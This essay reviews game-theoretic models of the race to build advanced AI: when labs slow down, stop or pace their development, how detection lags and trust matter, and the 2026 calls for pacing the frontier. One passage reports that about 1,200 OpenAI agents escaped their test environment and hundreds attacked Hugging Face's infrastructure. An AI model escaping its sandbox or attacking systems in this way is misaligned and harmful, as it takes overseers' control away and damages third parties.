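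Severity also has a large effect in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, instead of nine times, the chance of doom needed for a stable pause falls from 10% to 1%. A commenter pointed out that leaders may value winning very highly, because a superintelligent AI might save them from ageing and death. The ratio could then be much lower than the size of the catastrophe suggests.

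### Separating the motives for speed

In Tan's model, a rival that waits does not reduce the danger. Gan assumes that each of three labs contributes a third of the danger, so a lab that slows down makes all three somewhat safer. Gan can then compare this benefit with what the lab loses by slowing down.

Delay gives safety research more time before each level of capability, but it also means more time spent with dangerous systems. Gan combines these two effects in the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period). If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even labs acting together would not slow down.

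In the main scenario, a month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the commercial prize. The lab controls only a third of the danger, so it slows down only if the value of a month is at least three times the combined 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so they get the full reduction in danger and no lab's chance of winning changes. Delay is then worthwhile if the value of a month is above 0.25%.

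Gan divides the 8.3% into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for the danger that each lab imposes on the others, and 7.5 for the contest. The last part is so large partly because labs that count only a third of the danger also give three times as much weight to the contest. The two causes therefore reinforce each other:

| What influences the labs | Required value of a month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
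|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, and danger imposed on others | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Danger imposed on others only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures are for labs that use 5% of their computing power for safety research. If the labs also raise that share to 25%, the risk under the common rule falls to about 4%.

Racing and the common rule differ by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. If each lab already counts all the danger it creates, removing the contest eliminates only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the full gap. The 65% given earlier is the average of these two percentages, which measure different effects.

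If labs immediately published every capability finding, both causes would disappear. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the labs equally, so each lab would weigh the whole danger against the whole gain in time. Gan calls this an ideal form of open source. In practice, labs release their findings late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also use what they release.

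In this model, labs respond to the probability of a catastrophe but not to its full severity. A catastrophe destroys every lab's stake in the industry's future, and the model leaves out any other harm, so the labs would choose the same speed whether the catastrophe bankrupted them or killed everyone. Doubling the hazard at every level of capability would also double the value of a month, giving the labs more reason to slow down.

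More danger doesn't always make the labs more cautious, however, because their choice depends on how much of the danger a delay removes. If safety research is 25% more productive, the racing labs raise the share of computing power they use to go faster from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls from 75% to 66%. If it is 25% less productive, they raise that share to the maximum of 95%, and the risk rises to 89%, because a delay no longer reduces the risk enough to justify losing ground.

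### How far the calibration can be trusted

Gan took the 18-month period, the 75% risk and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He derived the productivity of safety research from the group's judgment, in the same example, that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to 40%. He assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, that the prize is half the industry's value, and that computing power doubles every six months.

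Discounting and the danger imposed on others explain 0.75 of the 8.3%, and the contest has to account for the rest because Gan fitted its strength to the assumed speed. He has no independent measurement of how much a lead is worth. In his baseline, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. If the contest were half as sensitive to a lead, the labs would devote 8% of their computing power to capability research and the risk would be 49%.

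The results depend just as much on the assumed danger. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The required value of a month falls to 1.7%, and the contest accounts for 69% of the difference in risk if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%. The danger imposed on others now explains more of the difference than the contest does.

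The method fails for some plausible inputs. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes the labs choose a 50% share, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. Gan can still use the original contest strength. The labs then race at the maximum share, and removing the contest first still eliminates about 91% of the difference in risk. The method also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because discounting and the danger imposed on others are then enough to push the labs past the assumed speed even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though Gan expects a full-speed race to be riskier than these general estimates suggest.

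## How far do rivals go before they stop for good?

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep going until their AI surpasses human scientists, but developers could also stop before then. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and work out how far two firms would go without an agreement. The results below come from the August 2026 version. MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists a revision dated November.

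### The rules

Both firms start at level zero and advance at the same fixed speed. If time is measured in years, a firm's level is the number of years it has spent developing. Either firm can stop at any moment, but it can't restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. (In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed while safety advances.) A firm that has stopped still earns a profit, but the profit shrinks as its rival advances.

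The danger depends only on the more advanced firm and ends once both have stopped. It can be pictured as a hidden threshold that triggers a disaster when a firm first crosses it. The firm that is behind adds no danger because it covers ground the leader has already shown to be safe. A disaster permanently reduces both firms' profits to zero.

### A ceiling and a floor

Like the monopolist described earlier, a firm compares the hazard rate with the percentage by which another year of development would raise its profit. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison, because the firm earns its current profit in the meantime whether it continues or stops.

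The ceiling is the level at which a firm would stop if it always assumed its rival would advance no further. While both firms are racing, this assumption is wrong and makes progress look more profitable than it is, because the firm counts each step as a gain on its rival even though the rival is taking the same step. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium goes beyond this level.

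The floor is the level at which a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival stays at level zero, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its own progress. The last firm to stop has a rival at level zero or higher, so it has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The firms also can't stop together below the floor, because each would do better to go on a moment longer, see the other stop, and then continue alone.

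### An example with numbers

In our own worked example, a firm at level x with a rival at level y earns a yearly profit of (1 + x)/√(1 + y), and the hazard rate is 0.2 at every level. Progress raises the firm's profit at a rate of 1/(1 + x) a year, whatever the rival's level. This rate falls from 25% at level 3 to 20% at level 4, where it equals the hazard rate.

The ceiling and the floor are therefore both 4, so both firms stop there in every equilibrium. The chance of a disaster before they stop is 1 − exp(−0.2 × 4), or 55%.

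Suppose instead that the firms advanced in step and chose a common stopping point to maximize their joint profit. Each would earn √(1 + x), which grows at only half the rate, 1/(2(1 + x)), because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. This rate falls to 20% at level 1.5, where the chance of disaster is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. The table gives the present value of each firm's expected profits at a discount rate of 5%:

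| Where the firms stop | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 0% | 20.0 |
| Both at 1.5 | 26% | 23.4 |
| Both at 4 | 55% | 20.5 |
| One at 1.5, the other at 4 | 55% | 11.5 and 27.8 |

The race to level 4 leaves the firms barely better off than if neither had developed anything. They would do better if both stopped at 1.5, but neither can bring this about by stopping alone, because the other would carry on to 4. The firm that stopped would face the same danger as if it had kept up, and would earn half the profit.

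In this example, a monopolist would also go to level 4. A monopolist has no reason to count the harm that its progress would do to a competitor, so the floor does not measure what the two firms could achieve by cooperating.

A safer technology doesn't help here either. If the hazard rate is halved to 0.1, both firms go on to level 9, and the chance of disaster rises from 55% to 59%. A monopolist would react the same way, so this risk compensation doesn't depend on having a rival.

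### Why a visible stop brings another

The proof of the ceiling starts with a firm at level 4 whose rival has already stopped. The firm stops at once, because going further would raise its profit by less than 20% a year and the hazard rate is 20%.

When two firms are both still developing at level 4, each does better to stop, whatever it expects its rival to do next. If one stops, the other sees it and, by the reasoning just given, stops immediately, so the first firm keeps its profit of √5 a year and the danger is over. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays at level 4, and even then continuing isn't worth the risk.

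The same argument fails at level 3, because the other firm's profit would still be growing at 25% a year and it would not stop too. Above level 4, each firm wants to stop if the other does, and a firm can make the other stop by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh extend the argument to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the next will see it and stop too, and the last firm prefers to stop even with no other firm left to follow it.

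### When the floor is below the ceiling

The two bounds separate when falling behind affects how much a firm gains from progress. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms share a prize that grows with their technology, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. A parameter γ measures how strongly the shares respond to a lead. When γ is 1, a lead of one level gives a firm 73% of the prize, and when γ is 2, it gives 88%. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, with each level. Their formulas give these results:

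| Sensitivity to a lead (γ) | Floor | Chance of disaster at the floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 44% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 36% | 4.7 | 94% |

The ceiling rises with γ because firms that are level can win a lot of the prize by edging ahead. The floor eventually falls because a firm that is far ahead already has nearly all of it.

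Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different levels below it. A firm may stop first because its rival then gains less by continuing and soon stops too, which ends the danger earlier. When γ is 2 and both firms expect the same one to stop first, we calculate that this firm stops just below level 4 and its rival at about 4.2. The chance of disaster is then 89%, compared with 94% if both go to the ceiling. The firm that stops first gets only 38% of the prize, so each would rather stop second. If a firm loses enough by falling behind, neither is willing to stop before the other, and both go to the ceiling in every equilibrium.

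### When a stop is hard to see

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a lab has ended a secret project. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let the news of a stop arrive after a random delay. The news is always true, but silence could mean that the rival is still developing or that it has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

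The paper illustrates this with a very dangerous technology. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%. The hazard rate is 1, so a disaster would come after one year on average, and the discount rate is 10%. (These numbers break the paper's condition that the discount rate exceed the difference between 50% and 25%, but the results hold without it.) Since 50% is below the hazard rate, the ceiling is zero, and two firms that could see each other would stop immediately.

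Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, since the danger ends. Racing until the disaster is worth 1.18. Stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never finds out, because the danger continues and the rival takes part of the profit. The sooner the rival finds out, the closer the value of stopping first gets to 10.

Racing forever is an equilibrium if the detection rate, which is 1 divided by the average delay in years, is below

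rα/(λ − α + β),

where r is the discount rate, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress and λ is the hazard rate. With these numbers, the dividing line is 0.1 × 0.5/0.75, or 1/15, which corresponds to an average delay of 15 years. In this equilibrium, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Both stopping at once can still be an equilibrium too, so slow detection makes ruin possible but not inevitable.

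With detection expected to take fifteen years and the disaster expected within one, the news has only a 6% chance of arriving first, but that is enough to make stopping alone as good as racing. If both firms understand how dangerous the technology is, even poor monitoring rules out endless racing in this example. A higher hazard rate also lowers the required detection rate.

Endless racing also requires profits that keep growing at a substantial rate. In the earlier example, where profit is (1 + x)/√(1 + y), further progress eventually adds almost nothing. So racing forever is never an equilibrium, as long as news of a stop arrives at some positive rate, however slow. At a discount rate of 5%, a firm at level 4 already does better by stopping than by racing forever if the news takes less than about 21 years to arrive on average.

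Even when detection is fast enough to rule out endless racing, each firm prefers to stop second, because it gains a small lead by continuing until it learns that the other has stopped. Both may therefore keep racing past the ceiling, in what economists call a war of attrition.

Fast detection keeps this war of attrition short. With the dangerous technology and an average detection delay of one week, stopping second instead of first is worth about 0.14 years of current profit, while each year in which both firms continue costs each firm 7.5 years of current profit. A firm will therefore hold out only if it expects its rival to stop within about a week.

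Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper bound on how far the firms go past the ceiling on average. For short delays, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. In this example, it is about five months if the average delay is a week and 15 days if the average delay is a day. The bound applies only to average delays shorter than about 20 days. It also requires that a rival's progress keep reducing a firm's profit by at least some minimum percentage, which isn't true in the square-root example.

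### When a rival may never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even after learning that the firm had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops, and that neither knows which type the other is. A sane firm would also act like the crazy type if it believed the technology was much safer than it is.

With the same dangerous technology and an average delay of two years, a rational firm can expect the following values, in years of current profit:

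| What the firm does | If the rival is rational | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once, when a rational rival also stops at once | 10 | 0.74 |
| Waits for news that such a rival has stopped, then stops | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, and a rational rival follows when it learns | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races forever, as does its rival | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When a rational rival would stop at the same moment, the firm can either stop without proof or keep developing until it has proof. Stopping without proof raises the firm's payoff by 10 − 5.45 = 4.55 if the rival is rational and lowers it by 0.44 if the rival never stops. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, a probability of 8.7%.

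The firm has to go first when a rational rival would stop only after hearing the news. Going first gains the firm 2.07 compared with racing forever (3.24 − 1.18, calculated before rounding), so the probability must be at least 17.4%.

Fudenberg and Koh divide the level of trust, the probability that each firm gives to its rival being rational, into three zones. With these numbers, they are:

- Below 8.7%, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
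- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop at once and also an equilibrium for them to race forever.
- Above 17.4%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a rational firm would rather stop first. Stopping at once still is.

In the highest zone, two rational firms might still hold out against each other for too long. The chance that both race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the odds needed for going first to the actual odds. If trust is 50%, the bound is 0.21², or about 4%. It is a square because both firms must hold out, and if one were too likely to do so, the other would give up waiting and stop. The bound doesn't cover the case where one firm really is the type that never stops, which makes disaster certain whatever the other does.

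### Why faster detection can first hurt and then help

Faster detection makes stopping first less risky, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for proof more attractive, which tempts a firm to continue when it and its rival were supposed to stop together. If the average delay falls from two years to six months, the value of stopping first against a rational rival rises from 3.24 to 6.27, and the value of waiting for proof rises from 5.45 to 8.08. Stopping together is worth 10 in both cases.

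Fudenberg and Koh follow two firms whose odds of being rational are 0.09, a trust of 8.3%. Their formulas give:

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What firms with 8.3% trust do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | stop at once or race forever |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | race forever |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | one can stop first and the other follow |

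Shortening the delay from three years to one therefore removes the equilibrium in which rational firms stop early. At this level of trust, early stopping disappears when the delay falls below 2.3 years and returns when it falls below about seven months. It returns in a different form, in which one firm stops first and the other waits for the news. The guarantee is also weak at first, since at six months the bound still allows up to a 90% chance that two rational firms race forever.

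With these numbers, the reversal occurs only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Firms with more trust can always stop together or rely on one of them to go first, and firms with less could not stop together even when detection was slow. If trust is below 4.7%, no improvement in detection helps, because even an immediate response from a rational rival would not make up for the risk of facing one that never stops.

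These levels of trust are low because the technology is so dangerous that racing forever is worth very little. Firms need much more trust before they will stop if the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, it is still above the 50% gain from progress, so two firms that trusted and could see each other would still stop at once. But with an average delay of two years, all firms race forever if trust is below 38%, and the reversal occurs between about 34% and 42%.

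## When can rivals slow down together without an enforcer?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, whereas a firm that stopped in the race just described could never start again. They ask when firms that care only about profit would keep development at a safe speed without a government or treaty forcing them to.

### A safety threshold that moves

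Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once its capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster occurs at hazard rate λ, which may be constant or grow with the gap. As before, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing technology stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

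A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at a rate of exp(αA − βB). At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing. The discount rate r must exceed α − β, because otherwise a race without disasters would have infinite value.

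They compare two ways of playing this game. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on where the two stand:

- Tied firms below the threshold race up to it, and then both advance at speed g.
- Tied firms a little above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level. The leader either races on or waits for the laggard, which means advancing at speed g if it is on the threshold and pausing if it is above. Once the firms are level, they follow the rules for a tie.

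The laggard has a reason to hurry, because the leader is more willing to wait when the gap will soon close.

### Two cutoffs for the hazard

Slowing from full speed to g costs a firm some growth in profit. If its rival slows down too, the loss is (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival keeps racing from behind, the loss is (1 − g)α, because the firm gives up its own progress and the rival's still eats into its profit. In both cases, the firm avoids the hazard for as long as nobody exceeds the threshold. These two losses are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem, which describes Markov-perfect equilibria:

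| Hazard rate λ | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| between the cutoffs | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| above (1 − g)α | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

When the hazard is low, a firm gains by leaving a pacing arrangement and racing forever. Its rival can never get ahead, so the firm faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much profit. Each firm can therefore secure the value of a joint race whatever the other does, and at a low hazard that value is higher than the value of pacing.

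Between the cutoffs, a firm that stops pacing wins no lead, because its rival follows at full speed and the resulting race is worth less to the firm than pacing. Slowing down alone also gains nothing if the rival always races. If the firms are tied, the rival moves ahead and creates the same danger. If the firm that slows has a small lead, it gets a short period of safety and then loses the lead.

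Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold values that short period of safety more than its lead. It would slow down even if its rival never did, so the racing profile is not an equilibrium.

If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold equally valuable.

### The middle region in numbers

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The hazard lies between them, so both profiles are equilibria. For tied firms on the threshold, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.400 times current profit, and racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/2.9, or 0.345 times current profit.

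Pacing carries no risk, while racing always ends in disaster, after 1.1 units of time on average. Yet racing lowers each firm's value by only 14%, because the firm discounts the future heavily and counts only its own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

Now suppose that one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader waits, the laggard needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh give the last two values in this table, and the first is our own arithmetic, as are the other calculations for this example below:

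| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Leader waits, then both pace | 0.370 |
| Leader waits, then both race | 0.340 |
| Both race throughout | 0.345 |

The leader acts the same way in both rows until the laggard draws level, but it benefits from waiting only in the first. The rows differ in how the leader expects both of them to behave afterwards.

The pacing profile leads to pacing only from some starting points. With these numbers, a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is below about 0.29. A larger lead takes too long to close, so the leader races forever. Tied firms pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold. Farther above it, they would lose too much growth and face too much danger during the pause, so they race until the disaster comes. If the hazard grows gradually with distance, a leader above the threshold may race a little further before it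 waits.

### What moves the cutoffs

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. In the example, only racing is an equilibrium if g is below 0.1, both racing and pacing are equilibria if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is an equilibrium if g is above 0.55. When safety advances quickly, firms give up little growth by matching its speed.

Safety work therefore supports pacing if it speeds up the threshold, but undermines pacing if it makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous. If researchers cut the hazard from 0.9 to 0.45, it falls below the lower cutoff, and two firms that had been pacing without any risk will race until there is a disaster. This is an extreme case of the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' game.

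Even very fast safety progress doesn't always rule out racing. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it. If g is close to 1, two racing firms pull away from the threshold so slowly that the hazard stays small for a long time. With the example's other values, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard grows by less than 4 per unit of distance.

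Patience affects the cutoffs only when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

### Can the firms do better by remembering?

The equilibria so far are Markov-perfect, so firms respond only to the current state of the race, not to past conduct. If firms could also respond to past conduct, they could use the grim-trigger threat from RAND's repeated game, in which both pace until one races, and then both race forever. The punishment is only a return to racing, not the sabotage that some proposals for the United States and China rely on.

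Fudenberg and Koh analyze the grim trigger for a wider class of profit functions, assuming that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Permanent pacing is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if every firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every capability level they would reach. With the exponential profits of the basic model, this again requires the effective hazard to be at least the lower cutoff, so memory doesn't make permanent pacing possible at any lower hazard.

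If the hazard is low and r + λ is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), joint racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome from a tie on the threshold. That expression equals 5 in the example, so a discount rate of 3 is too low for the theorem to apply. The theorem leaves open whether patient firms could find a more elaborate arrangement.

When r exceeds α and safety advances at more than half of full speed, Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If a firm pauses, its rival is in front and has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, which protects both firms. Pausing therefore guarantees each firm a minimum payoff. Strategies that created too much danger would give the firms less than this minimum, so they could not form an equilibrium.

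However, cooperation between the firms is not always safe. If the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, and r + λ is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. People outside the firms would bear part of the added danger, but the model leaves out their losses.

### Development behind closed doors

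AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, a firm sees its rival's capability only at deployment, which is also when the capability starts to earn profits and create danger.

The lag lets a firm abandon pacing and race unseen for L units of time. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps for good. In the example, this deviation is worth

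0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L).

The value of racing secretly is 0.345 with no lag and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows. It equals the value of pacing, 0.400, at a lag of about 0.61 units of time, so joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than that. At this point, the secret racer would gain a lead of 0.30 and earn about 36% more than in a tied race.

To put this in years, suppose that a unit of time is ten years. A firm's own full-speed progress then raises its profit by 20% a year, its rival's lowers it by 10%, the discount rate is 30% and the hazard is 9% a year. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard:

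| Hazard per year | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

Once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff of 10%, racing is not worth the danger even against a rival that never finds out, so secrecy no longer matters. The time scale matters as much as the hazard. If automated research made all these rates ten times as high, the longest lag in the 9% row would shrink from six years to about seven months.

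Patience also helps. Lowering the discount rate in the example from 3 to 1.2 raises the longest lag from 0.61 to 1.93 units of time but does not change the two cutoffs.

A shorter detection lag never makes restraint harder in this game, whereas it could at first in the game with irreversible stopping. But a shorter lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

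### The calls and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories also wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace this acceleration deliberately, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

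An accident that month made the danger more concrete. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta, which pressed on.

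Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he believed that spending an extra year or two on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk.

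His rivals replied favourably. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties or limit on speed.

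In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies. One of its five principles is a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable model could not help develop the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

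Companies do sometimes slow down alone, but this is weak evidence against the model. The pauses were short, and OpenAI's followed an accident with its own systems. A company that expects its next accident to bring lawsuits or damage its reputation has a private reason for caution. The model leaves this out because it includes only a danger that both firms share equally. Companies also continued to release new AI models. *AI #196*, thezvi's survey of late November, mentions OpenAI's release of its 6.2 models.

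### Which quantities could these events change?

Outside evaluators affect the lag more directly than they affect the model's other quantities. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators, such as the research group METR, as a way for firms to reveal internal progress before deployment. This works only if the information reaches rivals and they believe it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. But thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property, which includes the secret progress that rivals would need to know about.

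OpenAI has suggested a more direct measure, perplexity, which shows how well a base model predicts text after its first stage of training. It published the perplexity of its own base models over time and asked other companies to do the same. If they all did so promptly, each could see how fast the others were advancing without waiting for a release. Longer safety tests before release could mean that rivals learn of each other's progress later, unless companies disclose the models they have finished but not yet released.

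When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, and the public statements may have changed those expectations. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In the model, however, a firm slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down too, and a rival that plans to race loses nothing by endorsing restraint. Evidence of danger could matter more than statements, because if the hazard is high enough, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium, whatever they expect of each other. The Hugging Face attack may have raised the companies' estimates of that hazard.

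A legal speed limit would instead lower the top speed itself. If no firm could develop faster than 0.9, the upper cutoff in the example would fall from 1 to (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8. This is below the hazard of 0.9, so the racing profile would no longer be an equilibrium. But the limit would have to bind both firms, which takes an enforcer. Anthropic has set a limit that binds only itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use the model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate.

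Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. In the model, firms whose technology is at the safety threshold can keep advancing as fast as safety research does, firms slightly above it should pause completely, and firms far above it can no longer be relied on to slow down or stop. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Nobody has measured where the threshold is. Amodei proposes that an expert agency set limits on capability for a given level of safety, but he suggests no values.

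None of these measures changes α or β, which represent how much a company gains from being ahead. Gan therefore concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, although its audits could reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety. Companies in his model choose one speed for the whole race, so they can't react to anything an audit reveals about a rival. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's game can react, so an audit that revealed a company's speed could sustain pacing even if the gain from a lead stayed the same.

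### What if the laggard depends on the leader?

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, a laggard can always develop at full speed, even when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this assumption. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones closely. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American laboratories have already tested. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and would slow down as well.

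This would make restraint more attractive to the leader. In the example, suppose the laggard keeps up with a racing leader but can go no faster than 0.9 when the leader slows to 0.5. A leader on the threshold then prefers to wait however large its lead is, even if it expects a race once the laggard has caught up. If the laggard always moves at full speed, the leader waits only if its lead is below 0.29 and it expects pacing afterwards. The benefit disappears if the laggard can maintain its speed without the leader. ChinaTalk still expects limits on American computing power or research methods to reduce the United States' lead.

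### Does pacing protect the incumbents?

Critics suspect the leading companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden new companies with costs that only large, established ones can afford. The article also questions the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the head of an AI firm says companies could earn more by selling the models they already have, because training new ones costs billions of dollars and most business customers don't use the most advanced models.

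The model can't be used to test this suspicion, because its assumptions exclude the motive. In the model, development is free, and progress by both firms raises both firms' profits. If the hazard in the example were zero, racing would be worth 0.500 to each firm and pacing 0.400, so neither would want a joint slowdown. Real companies save money by slowing down together, and might want to do so even if the technology were safe. Their agreement to slow down is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it would be in the model.

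The model also has no customers and no new competitors. Pacing itself helps a laggard, since the leader waits for it to catch up, but a rule that only rich companies can satisfy would hurt laggards. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants his law to apply only to frontier companies. That answers part of the objection, but the law would still burden any company trying to join the frontier. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, however, fewer competitors would itself make AGI safer.

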